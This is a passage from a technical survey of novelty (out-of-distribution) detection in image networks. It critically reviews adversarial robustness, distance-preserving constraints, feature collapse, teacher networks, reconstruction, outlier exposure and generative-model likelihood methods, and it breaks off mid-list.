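In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested novelty detectors by altering novel images so that the detectors accepted them, and familiar images so that the detectors rejected them. Both errors can be dangerous, since a self-driving car might treat a mailbox as a stop sign or reject a real stop sign as unfamiliar. Changes of 1/255 per colour value were enough to defeat several detectors, including the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, the changes raised one detector's false positive rate by as much as 95.52 percentage points.

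Their method, ALOE, trains on the most harmful small changes to both familiar images and a separate collection of outliers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[H(u,\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta))\big]$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, $H$ is the cross-entropy between $u$ and the network's prediction, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The network learns to classify altered familiar images correctly and to spread its prediction evenly across the classes for altered outliers. Chen and colleagues report that AUROC under attack improved by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

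ALOE protects a small region around each image, which is a different task from noticing an attribute that the features ignore. The input (2, 50) is far from every familiar input, so training on slightly altered versions of those inputs would not help to detect it. The outliers could help if some had unusual values of $x_2$. Chen and colleagues took their outliers from a very large and varied collection of small web images, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a kind of novelty absent from the outliers. The detector also uses class probabilities, so the experiments do not show whether its features would suit a density score.

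The two parts of the loss can also conflict. Suppose a detector must accept everything within $\varepsilon$ of a familiar image and reject everything within $\varepsilon$ of a novel one. If the two images differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel, their average lies within $\varepsilon$ of both, so the detector would have to both accept and reject it. At $\varepsilon = 1/255$ this will hardly ever matter for photographs of different objects, but it becomes a serious problem as $\varepsilon$ grows.

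### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show that ordinary classifiers face a similar conflict. Some harmless changes to an input are larger than the smallest change that turns it into an example of another class. For instance, shifting a whole digit slightly can alter many pixels, while Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering only 20.

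Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to an image $x$ that changes its true class. If training makes the classifier ignore all changes up to some $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, larger harmless changes can still alter its prediction. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier must give the old label to an image that now belongs to another class. A different measure of distance would avoid this problem only if it placed each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a measure would allow perfect classification by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task.

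Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 40 people as judges. One classifier had a proof that its correct predictions on 87% of the test digits would not change if each pixel changed by up to 0.4. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and most of the judges agreed on a new label for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited digits, which is about chance. It agreed with them on 63% of 100 digits altered by an algorithm (the paper's introduction gives 60%). The proof was correct, but it covered edits that changed which digit people saw, where the prediction should have changed too.

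Other robust classifiers did worse than an unprotected network on the digits whose meaning had changed. When the algorithm made changes of up to 0.4, the unprotected network agreed with people on 51% of these digits, while Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist small changes, agreed on 8%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but do not define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and is hard to alter with small changes. Training with slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the unprotected one.

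These results concern the final decision, and Tramèr and colleagues state that their argument implies nothing about hidden features. Robust training can have the opposite effect on those features. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones trained to resist small changes to an image. They altered one image until its features matched those of a second, the target. In the ordinary networks, the result still looked like the starting image. In the robust networks, it came to resemble the target, even when the target was from a class absent from training. Matching the features closely required much larger changes than the networks had learned to resist.

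This is encouraging for density scores, since a novel object would have to look more like a familiar one to share its features. But the search started from particular images and followed gradients, so its failure to find a collision does not prove that none exists. The altered images resembled their targets in their main visual features but did not match them exactly, so even a robust network may map inputs that differ only in a fine detail, such as an intact metal part and one with a hairline crack, to nearly the same features. Engstrom and colleagues did not test a novelty detector on these features.

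## Forcing the feature map to preserve distances

Several groups have tried to rule out feature collisions through the way they build and train the network. They want inputs that are far apart to have features that are far apart. A map $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$K_L\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le K_U\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

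The lower bound is meant to prevent feature collapse. If a novel input lies at least $r$ from every training input, its features lie at least $K_L r$ from those of every training input. In the two-attribute example, the map $z = x_1$ has $K_L = 0$, because (2, 50) and (2, 0) are 50 units apart but have the same feature. With $K_L = 0.1$, their features would have to differ by at least 5. The upper bound limits how much the features change when the input changes slightly. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that too much sensitivity to small changes can harm generalisation.

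A detector needs both bounds. Suppose an ordinary new photograph lies within $d$ of its nearest training image and a novel one lies at least $r$ from all of them. The ordinary photograph's features then lie at most $K_U d$ from the nearest training features, and the novel one's lie at least $K_L r$ away. Unscaled nearest-neighbour distance is therefore guaranteed to rank the novel image higher only if $r/d$ exceeds $K_U/K_L$. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) call $K_U/K_L$ the distortion in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*. The guarantee is weaker for a fitted Gaussian, whose density can be high where there are no training features.

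### A penalty and a normalisation

DUQ imposes the condition by adding a gradient penalty to the training loss. Postels and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, write it as

$$\lambda\left(\lVert \nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F - 1\right)^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives. The penalty discourages derivatives that are too small as well as those that are too large. But it is only one term in the loss, it acts only at the inputs used in training, and it measures only the overall size of the derivatives. The map $z = x_1$ has derivatives 1 and 0, so its norm is exactly 1 and its penalty is zero, even though it ignores $x_2$ completely. A positive lower bound would require a response in every direction.

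SNGP, DUE and DDU use spectral normalisation instead. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the training program rescales matrices to keep this norm below a limit. By itself, this gives only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual layers, which compute $F(x) = x + h(x)$, where $h$ is a small network. If $h$ shrinks all distances by at least a factor $c$ below 1, then

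$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert \ge \lVert x-x'\rVert - \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \ge (1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

So $h$ can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. By the same reasoning, the layer stretches distances by at most a factor of $1+c$.

Unlike DDU, which keeps the usual classifier, SNGP and DUE replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training examples. SNGP uses an approximation that loses this property when there is a lot of data. In a small regression test by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), who developed DUE, SNGP's uncertainty in a region without data was large after 1,000 training points but almost vanished after a million. DUE, which represents the training data with a small set of learned points (ten for CIFAR-10), stayed uncertain in that region.

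### Why deep-kernel training rewards collapse

Deep kernel learning trains a feature map and a Gaussian process together. A kernel assigns each pair of feature vectors a similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $N$ training inputs with labels $y$, training maximises

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\log|S| - \tfrac12\, y^\top S^{-1}y + \text{constant}, \qquad S = \sigma_f^2\,(K + \hat\sigma^2 I)$$

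Here $K$ contains the similarities, $\sigma_f^2$ sets the overall scale and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the relative amount of noise. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this objective itself encourages collapse.

1. At the best value of $\sigma_f$, the second term equals $-N/2$, whatever the features are.
2. The features can therefore improve the objective only through the first term, which rewards a small determinant.
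3. The determinant of $K$ is zero if two inputs have the same features. With almost no noise, moving them together can raise the objective without limit.

However, the best $\sigma_f$ also depends on the features, and this determines which inputs the objective favors merging. Take two inputs with similarity $\rho$ and no noise. If their labels are equal, the objective at the best scale is $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ plus a constant. If their labels are opposite, the logarithmic term changes sign. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 raises the objective by 2.65 when the labels are equal and lowers it by the same amount when they are opposite. The objective therefore increases when training removes whatever distinguishes inputs with the same label, and the network will then map a novel input that differs from them only in those respects to features among theirs. In practice, noise and the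 network's limited capacity keep the increase finite.

Two deep-kernel methods separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. But van Amersfoort and colleagues also changed the network from VGG-19 to a Wide ResNet, which, unlike VGG-19, has residual layers. A Wide ResNet with an ordinary output layer and no constraint already reached 0.932, so the constraint may account for only a small part of the improvement. A fairer test would put the Gaussian process on the same Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation.

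### What four layers guarantee

The layers' bounds multiply together. The table gives the bounds for four residual layers and the range of feature distances they allow for two inputs 10 units apart.

| $c$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distortion | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 18.6 | 1.8 to 33 |
| 0.65 | 0.015 | 7.4 | 494 | 0.15 to 74 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 13.0 | 130,321 | 0.001 to 130 |
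| 0.95 | 0.000006 | 14.5 | 2.3 million | 0.00006 to 145 |

With $c = 0.9$, moving an input by 10 units may move its features by only 0.001 after four layers. Nearest-neighbour distance is certain to rank a novel input above a familiar one only if the novel input is about 130,000 times as far from the training data as the familiar one. SNGP's image network has three groups of four such layers, so even if nothing between the groups lost information, the network would be guaranteed to preserve only a trillionth of the original distance.

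These worst cases occur only if every layer shrinks the same difference as much as it can. The constraint allows this, and training may encourage it for nuisance variation. In the two-attribute example, each layer could leave $x_1$ unchanged and use $h$ to subtract 90% of $x_2$. Four layers would turn (2, 50) into (2, 0.005). As with other shrunk differences, an exact Mahalanobis distance would still flag the input, but the nearest-neighbour distance and a Mahalanobis score with 0.01 added to each variance would both miss it.

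Published systems do not always meet this condition. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit in DUE to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A limit of 3 gives no lower bound on distances, since it allows $h(x) = -x$, which makes the residual layer output zero for every input. They also acknowledge that the layers that reduce image resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. In trained ResNets, they found that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of features, can stretch distances by a factor of about 12. DUE limits this factor, but SNGP does not.

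Wang and colleagues tested SNGP with $c$ below 1 and without batch normalisation, so that the bounds held for its residual blocks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.7% with $c = 0.95$ and 62.7% with $c = 0.35$, compared with about 96% for the usual version. Some of this loss probably comes from removing batch normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train, but the drop between the two values of $c$ shows that the constraint also lowers accuracy.

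### Whether small constants cause collapse

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, make the opposite complaint, that the constraint itself increases collapse. (Jiaxin Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of OpenOOD.) They cite a theorem about a function $f$ with a single output and an upper constant $\tau$. If the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, then

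$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)| > s\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the outputs more tightly around their mean, which they equate with more feature collapse.

The inequality is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound depends only on the ratio $s/\tau$. Suppose familiar features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a novel input has the feature 5. Dividing the whole map by ten gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a feature of 0.5, so the novel input is still five standard deviations from the mean. Nearest-neighbour distances keep their order, and a Gaussian fitted to the new features rescales by the same factor. Uniform shrinking affects only detectors with a fixed scale, such as those that use a fixed-width kernel or add a constant to the variances. Collapse requires the differences that mark an input as novel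 to shrink more than familiar variation does, which a theorem about a single population cannot show.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, DDAR, which compares the features with a set of learned reference vectors. They prove an upper bound for this step and call the result distance-preserving, but an upper bound alone cannot prevent collapse. The comparison also uses cosines, which ignore length, so the feature vectors $z$ and $2z$ produce the same output, a feature collision.

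### Tighter control of the bounds

Two designs from 2024 build the bounds into the network instead of limiting each weight matrix separately. One of them, BiLipNet, by Wang and colleagues, alternates layers that have chosen bounds with orthogonal layers, which leave distances unchanged. It reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a distortion of 18.6 per group of layers, while SNGP was less accurate even with a distortion of 2.3 million. So SNGP's poor trade-off comes partly from how it enforces the bounds. But the only test of novelty detection used two crescents of points in a plane. With $c = 0.1$, BiLipNet separated the outliers from the crescents, while SNGP did not fully separate them.

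Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set the bounds of a whole map with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y\big\{\langle y,x\rangle - F(y)\big\} + \alpha x$$

Here $F$ is a neural network built to be strongly convex. The change in the first part of the output never has a negative inner product with the change in the input, so adding $\alpha x$ guarantees that the ratio of output distance to input distance is at least $\alpha$. The ratio is at most $\alpha + \beta$.

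They replaced the gradient penalty in DUQ with this map and trained the resulting network on pictures of clothing. The AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for handwritten digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for pictures of letters. However, these networks used $\alpha = 0$, for which the guaranteed lower bound is zero, so a guaranteed minimum distance cannot explain the gain. The map may still keep different inputs apart without this guarantee.

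A test on smaller versions of the images used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so the distortion was at most 3. The AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.960 for letters but only from 0.870 to 0.876 for digits, and the change for digits was well within the variation between runs. These results are more encouraging, but Kinoshita and Toyoizumi did not vary $\alpha$ alone in these image tests, so the improvement may come from something else in the design. Too high a lower bound can also prevent learning. On the two crescents, $\alpha = 5$ left the network uncertain everywhere, with accuracy close to chance.

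### More pixels than features

Better control of the layers cannot make the feature map preserve all distances, because the features have fewer dimensions than the input. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while the Wide ResNet in DUE has 640 features. For any continuous map between spaces of these dimensions, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that every sphere in the input space, whatever its centre and radius, contains two opposite points with the same features. Two inputs can therefore be arbitrarily far apart and have exactly the same features, so no positive $K_L$ can hold for all pairs.

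Familiar images have such partners too. If the 640 features respond independently to small changes around a familiar image, that image lies on a 2,432-dimensional surface where the features never change. Most points on this surface may look like noise, and it does not follow that any real novel object lies there.

A map can still preserve distances within a smaller set of inputs. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and if they lie near a surface of few enough dimensions, 640 features could distinguish them all. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore define the bi-Lipschitz condition using distances on the "data manifold", the set where realistic inputs lie. Novel inputs may fall outside the set where the condition holds. If every training input in the two-attribute example had $x_2 = 0$, the map $z = x_1$ would preserve all distances between training inputs exactly,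 with both constants equal to 1, but it would still give (2, 50) the feature of a typical familiar input.

Choosing which distance to preserve is also difficult. With colour values from 0 to 1, brightening an entire CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it by $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.5$ units, while turning a black patch of 3 × 3 pixels white moves it by $\sqrt{27} = 5.2$. The brightening could come from a change in the weather, and the patch could be a defect in a product. A map that preserved pixel distances exactly would make the brighter image look slightly more novel than the defective one. A network has to distort pixel distances to ignore brightness and still notice the patch, but the constraint is meant to limit that distortion.

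### Detection with and without the constraint

The best-known illustration of the constraint's benefit comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who found that the feature densities of handwritten digits and clothing did not overlap in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but did in two older network designs. This result from one network and one pair of datasets does not establish a lower bound on distances or rule out overlap with other novel inputs. The comparison also changed both the architecture and the constraint. When Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the test, ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with and without spectral normalisation, so the separation did not depend on it.

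Results for the same methods also vary widely between studies. The table compares AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mukhoti and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, while Postels and colleagues used a ResNet-50.

| Method | House numbers, Mukhoti | House numbers, Postels | CIFAR-100, Mukhoti | CIFAR-100, Postels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.766 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
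| DDU | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.913 | 0.638 |

DDU was the best of the three in one study and the worst in the other. The ResNet-50 was less accurate than the Wide ResNet (88% compared with 96%), which may explain some of the difference. But if the guarantee were strong enough to matter, detection should have depended less on choices like which network was used. Even in the more favourable study, DUQ did worse than an ordinary network scored by the entropy of its class probabilities, which reached 0.944 on house numbers and 0.894 on CIFAR-100.

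If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularisation should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits at several regularisation strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They measured calibration, here meaning how well the uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse calibration (correlation −0.83). The correlations were 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU, but a smaller parameter means stronger regularisation in these two methods, so it is unclear whether tighter limits helped or hurt. Detection of novel inputs showed no strong link with regularisation strength.

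They suspect that distance between pixels is not meaningful for images. Another possible reason is that the test used a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers. If it had no residual connections, spectral normalisation imposed only the upper bound, so the results for SNGP and DDU are little evidence about the lower bound.

Even good detection of novel inputs would not guarantee good calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DDU's density separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of the class probabilities and 0.833 for SNGP. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. A constraint that preserves more of the input would tend to add more of this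 irrelevant information.

### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining. Their probabilistic skip connections take features from an earlier layer of an existing network, where training may have removed less information. They treat a layer as not collapsed if its variance ratio is above 0.2, and among those layers they choose the one where a nearest-class-mean classifier is most accurate. If that layer's ratio is very close to 0.2, they also use the layer just after the collapse. They then compress the features and fit a density to them, as in DDU.

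In VGG-16, a network without residual layers, this raised the AUROC for separating digits from clothing from 0.93 to 1.00 after rounding. An earlier layer still separated the clothing almost perfectly, so the later layers had made it harder to detect. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using an earlier layer for classification as well as detection reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.8%.

The comparison of layers also suggests that spectral normalisation delays neural collapse. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer with normalisation, but fell below 0.2 earlier without it. This delay could help some detectors even when the formal lower bound is negligible or absent. However, a layer chosen by this ratio may preserve the differences between two photographs of cats and still have lost what distinguishes a cat from an unfamiliar animal.

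## Keeping information that the task did not need

Reading an earlier layer recovers only information that the network has not yet discarded, and a distance constraint preserves pixel differences whether or not they matter. Other fixes add information from outside the classification task, which can come from a network trained on other data, a second training objective, examples of novel inputs, or a model of the whole input.

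### A second network as a filter

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues put a frozen copy of DINOv2 in front of the usual detector. They call this a domain filter.

1. Run the training images through DINOv2 and store their features.
2. Find each training image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99% of these distances do not exceed.
3. For a new image, compute the same distance. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the image as novel.
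4. Otherwise, pass the image to an ordinary detector that uses the task network.

DINOv2 learned from a wide variety of images, and nobody has since trained it to ignore what all tissue slides have in common. The task network has learned to distinguish the classes.

The table gives average results for ResNet-50 on the ten Domain Bench collections other than Rock. Each figure is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags as novel when it catches 95% of the novel ones. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score from the class scores.

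| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 neighbours alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Task network, nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| The same with the filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Task network, ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| The same with the filter | 72.3% | 4.1% |
| Task network, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| The same with the filter | 60.0% | 11.8% |

DINOv2 alone separates images from other domains almost perfectly but does little better than chance on new classes. The filter therefore removes most false alarms for other domains but hardly changes the results for new classes, because an unknown type of tissue still looks like tissue and passes to the second stage.

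The weak result for Mahalanobis is odd, because a filter that rejects nearly all foreign images should give about the same result whatever detector follows it. On the tissue slides, the rate was 0.2% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.7% with ReAct, but 6.9% with Mahalanobis. DINOv2 alone had a rate of 0.0% on those slides, so its features cannot be the cause. The more likely cause is how the Mahalanobis version combines the scores of the two stages.

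The threshold is a weak point of the method. It was about 0.47 for tissue slides and 1.08 for food, but often about 1.78 for Rock, which contains outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop. A threshold that loose lets many foreign images through, and the false alarm rate for the filter with the nearest-neighbour distance was 52.5%. The DINOv2 distance alone had a rate of 6.6%, so the problem was the threshold, not the features. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered the rate to 27.9%, but a filter set this way rejects about 2% of ordinary images, however good the second detector is.

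DINOv2 may also have been trained on images like the "foreign" ones. To address this, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, which they consider unfamiliar to DINOv2. Its features separated these from tissue slides with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This is reassuring, but chest X-rays look nothing like magnified tissue, so slides of another organ or from a faulty scanner would be a harder test.

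### Teaching the task network what the second one knows

The filter requires two networks at run time. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues use DINOv2 only during training, as a teacher for the task network. Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's features, $\mu$ their mean over the training set, and $P_{\text{cls}}$ the projection onto the directions that separate the teacher's class means. The teacher supplies the target

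$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

which contains the variation in the teacher's features other than the differences between class means. A small extra network $h$ tries to predict this target from the task network's features $z$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. To predict the target, $z$ has to contain information that classification alone would not require. After training, the engineer discards the teacher and $h$.

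The next table gives the false alarm rates for ResNet-50, averaged over eight collections including Rock.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | New classes, ordinary training | New classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
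| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |

The three feature-based scores improved by about 11 to 12 points at detecting inputs from other domains. (The paper's abstract gives 12.87 for the nearest-neighbour distance, but its table implies 12.27.) Unlike the filter, this training also improved detection of new classes. Average classification accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on Yoga fell by 4.1 points. The effective rank of the features rose from 5.2 to 12.1 on tissue slides and from 4.5 to 47.0 on Yoga.

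The teacher, with a Mahalanobis score, had a false alarm rate of 1.09% for other domains, so the task network acquired only part of the teacher's ability to detect them. The formula for the target suggests why. Subtracting $\mu$ removes everything that all the training images share. Suppose the teacher has three features: $x_1$ separates the classes, $x_2$ varies within each class, and $x_3$ is zero for every training image but not for images from other domains. The target is then $(0, x_2, 0)$, so the loss trains the task network to preserve $x_2$ but not $x_3$. Any better detection of other domains has to come from features that the network keeps to predict $x_2$ and that also happen to respond to images from those domains.

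The results for a second task network support this account. Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised its Mahalanobis rate for other domains from 1.09% to 22.30%, and adding a DINOv2 teacher lowered the rate only to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher had little to add because both networks started from the same weights. But the large rise from fine-tuning implies that the teacher still had much information that the task network had lost. A target that leaves out what the training images share would explain why the task network recovered so little of it.

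### Reconstruction

An auxiliary objective can also reward the network for preserving information without a second pretrained network. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels and colleagues add a decoder $D$ that tries to rebuild the input from the features:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(x, D(z))$$

In the two-attribute example, a decoder without access to $x_2$ could at best guess its mean, 0, which would give an average squared error of 1. Storing $x_2$ in the features removes this error and makes the input (2, 50) stand out.

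Features trained by reconstruction can also miss what is new about an input. Like the teacher's target, reconstruction gives the network no reason to encode anything that is constant in training. If every training image shows stained tissue, the decoder can learn the general look of stained tissue in its own weights and needs only the differences between slides from $z$. Small details also add little to the reconstruction error. On a CIFAR-10-sized image with values from 0 to 1, leaving out a crack ten pixels long, one pixel wide and 0.5 darker than its surroundings adds 0.0024 to the mean squared error, while getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.05 adds 0.0025. A network with limited room in its features therefore gains about as much from recording a trivial change in brightness as from recording the crack.

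A later paper by Postels and colleagues, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguishes methods that preserve distances from methods that preserve information. It counts reconstruction among the second group, which it describes as independent of any choice of distance. That is true of an invertible network, which can't lose information before its final classification stage, but this reconstruction loss uses squared pixel error, which is itself a distance.

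In the 2020 experiments, reconstruction improved the detection of novel inputs, but near the training data it made uncertainty less clearly related to errors. Postels and colleagues left reconstruction out of their main method partly for this reason. As with distance constraints, features that preserve irrelevant variation also respond to changes that don't harm classification.

### Contrastive learning and the choice of alterations

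Contrastive methods preserve whatever distinguishes one image from another, except for what the random alterations change. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, describe this exception precisely. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two altered copies of an image and $z_1$ the representation of the first. The information in $z_1$ splits into two parts:

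$$I(v_1; z_1) = I(v_1; z_1 \mid v_2) + I(v_2; z_1)$$

The training method rewards the representation for keeping information that both altered copies share and penalises it for keeping information that the other copy lacks. If the alterations are small random shifts, for example, the representation loses the object's exact position.

They prove that this loses nothing about a label $y$ if each copy contains all the information about $y$ that the other does. How much else the representation loses depends on the alterations. The method discards nothing if the two copies are always identical, and everything except the label if the label is all they have in common, as a supervised information bottleneck would.

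The guarantee applies to labels that the alterations do not change. An engineer can check this for known classes, for instance by confirming that people still recognise a recoloured car, but nobody can check it for an unknown class, such as the earlier dish that was unusual only in its colour.

The usual contrastive objective does not penalise the first part. It is meant to maximise mutual information, and Federici and colleagues point out that an invertible encoder, which loses no information, can do this. What a real contrastive network ignores therefore also depends on its architecture and on how training estimates the mutual information, which makes it harder to predict from the list of alterations.

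Predicting how far an image has been rotated rewards features that reveal which way is up, so the task is nearly meaningless for tissue slides, which have no natural top. Yang and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an auxiliary task suited to one domain can be useless or harmful in another, and that classification usually takes precedence when the auxiliary task conflicts with it.

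### Training on examples of novelty

The most direct way to make a network notice novel inputs is to show it some. In outlier exposure, which Li and colleagues examine among several proposed remedies, the loss is that of ALOE without the deliberate alterations to the images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[H(u,\, p(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

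As before, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $H$ is the cross-entropy. The weight of the outliers is $\alpha$. With ten classes, the second term is smallest, at 2.30, when the network gives each class a probability of 10%. If the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, the term is 6.12. To lower this term, the network needs features that separate the outliers from familiar images, which ordinary classification does not require.

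Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a collection of small photographs. Detection improved on most tests with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy on familiar images also fell. On images with a covariate shift, it fell by over 10% relative to ordinary training, which is a serious loss for a system that should recognise familiar objects in unusual conditions. A cartoon dog may share features with the outliers, and the network has learned to give uncertain predictions for images with those features.

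Another option is to add a class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. They tested it on the other classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class, since these resemble cups. It could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the class names in a language model, which is only a rough guide to appearance. For example, the word "mouse" is also close to "keyboard", although the photographs show the animal.

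The low-rank output layer helps explain why the extra class adds so little. With two classes, the gradient of the loss at any step lies along only one direction of the feature space, and a third class adds one more. The network can achieve a low loss by learning whatever separates cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines, without learning what separates a hamster from a porcupine.

Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works only if the training outliers represent those the system will meet. That may be realistic in a factory with a known list of defects. They consider it unrealistic for autonomous driving, because the next unfamiliar object may resemble none of the earlier ones.

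### Modelling the whole input

A generative model estimates the density of the images themselves, so it has no classification task that would lead it to discard information. This works in the two-attribute example, because the density of $(x_1, x_2)$ is low at (2, 50). It has worked much less well on real images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that such models can give a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to images of the kind they were trained on. In a well-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

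Even a perfect density model of familiar images can rate foreign images as more familiar. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a familiar image is independently normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the values in a foreign image have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average squared distance from the mean is then 3,072 for familiar images and 768 for foreign ones, so the model gives foreign images a log density that is 1,152 units higher on average. Scored by density, almost all of the foreign images look more familiar than any real familiar image.

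One response is to test for typicality, which means accepting only inputs whose log density is close to the average for familiar data. In this example, the test would easily reject the foreign images, because their density is much too high. But it still relies on density, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that if a change of coordinates makes the familiar distribution uniform, every input has the same density and passes the typicality test.

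They also show that density can mislead even when it is measured in ordinary pixel values. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with each of the three colour values spread evenly between 0 and 10. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, with values between 255 and 256, and about one in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. A person would pick out the white pixels, but these are packed into a volume a thousand times smaller than the black ones, which cancels out their rarity and gives the two groups the same density. A density score flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

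### Why an invertible encoding does not settle the matter

Le Lan and Dinh prove that choosing the coordinates well is not enough to avoid this. Many generative models use an invertible network to map familiar images onto a standard distribution with known dense and sparse regions, such as a Gaussian. But for any two points in a space with at least two dimensions, there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

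1. Transform the data so that they are uniformly distributed.
2. Stretch the space if necessary, so that a circle centred midway between the two points fits inside the region with data.
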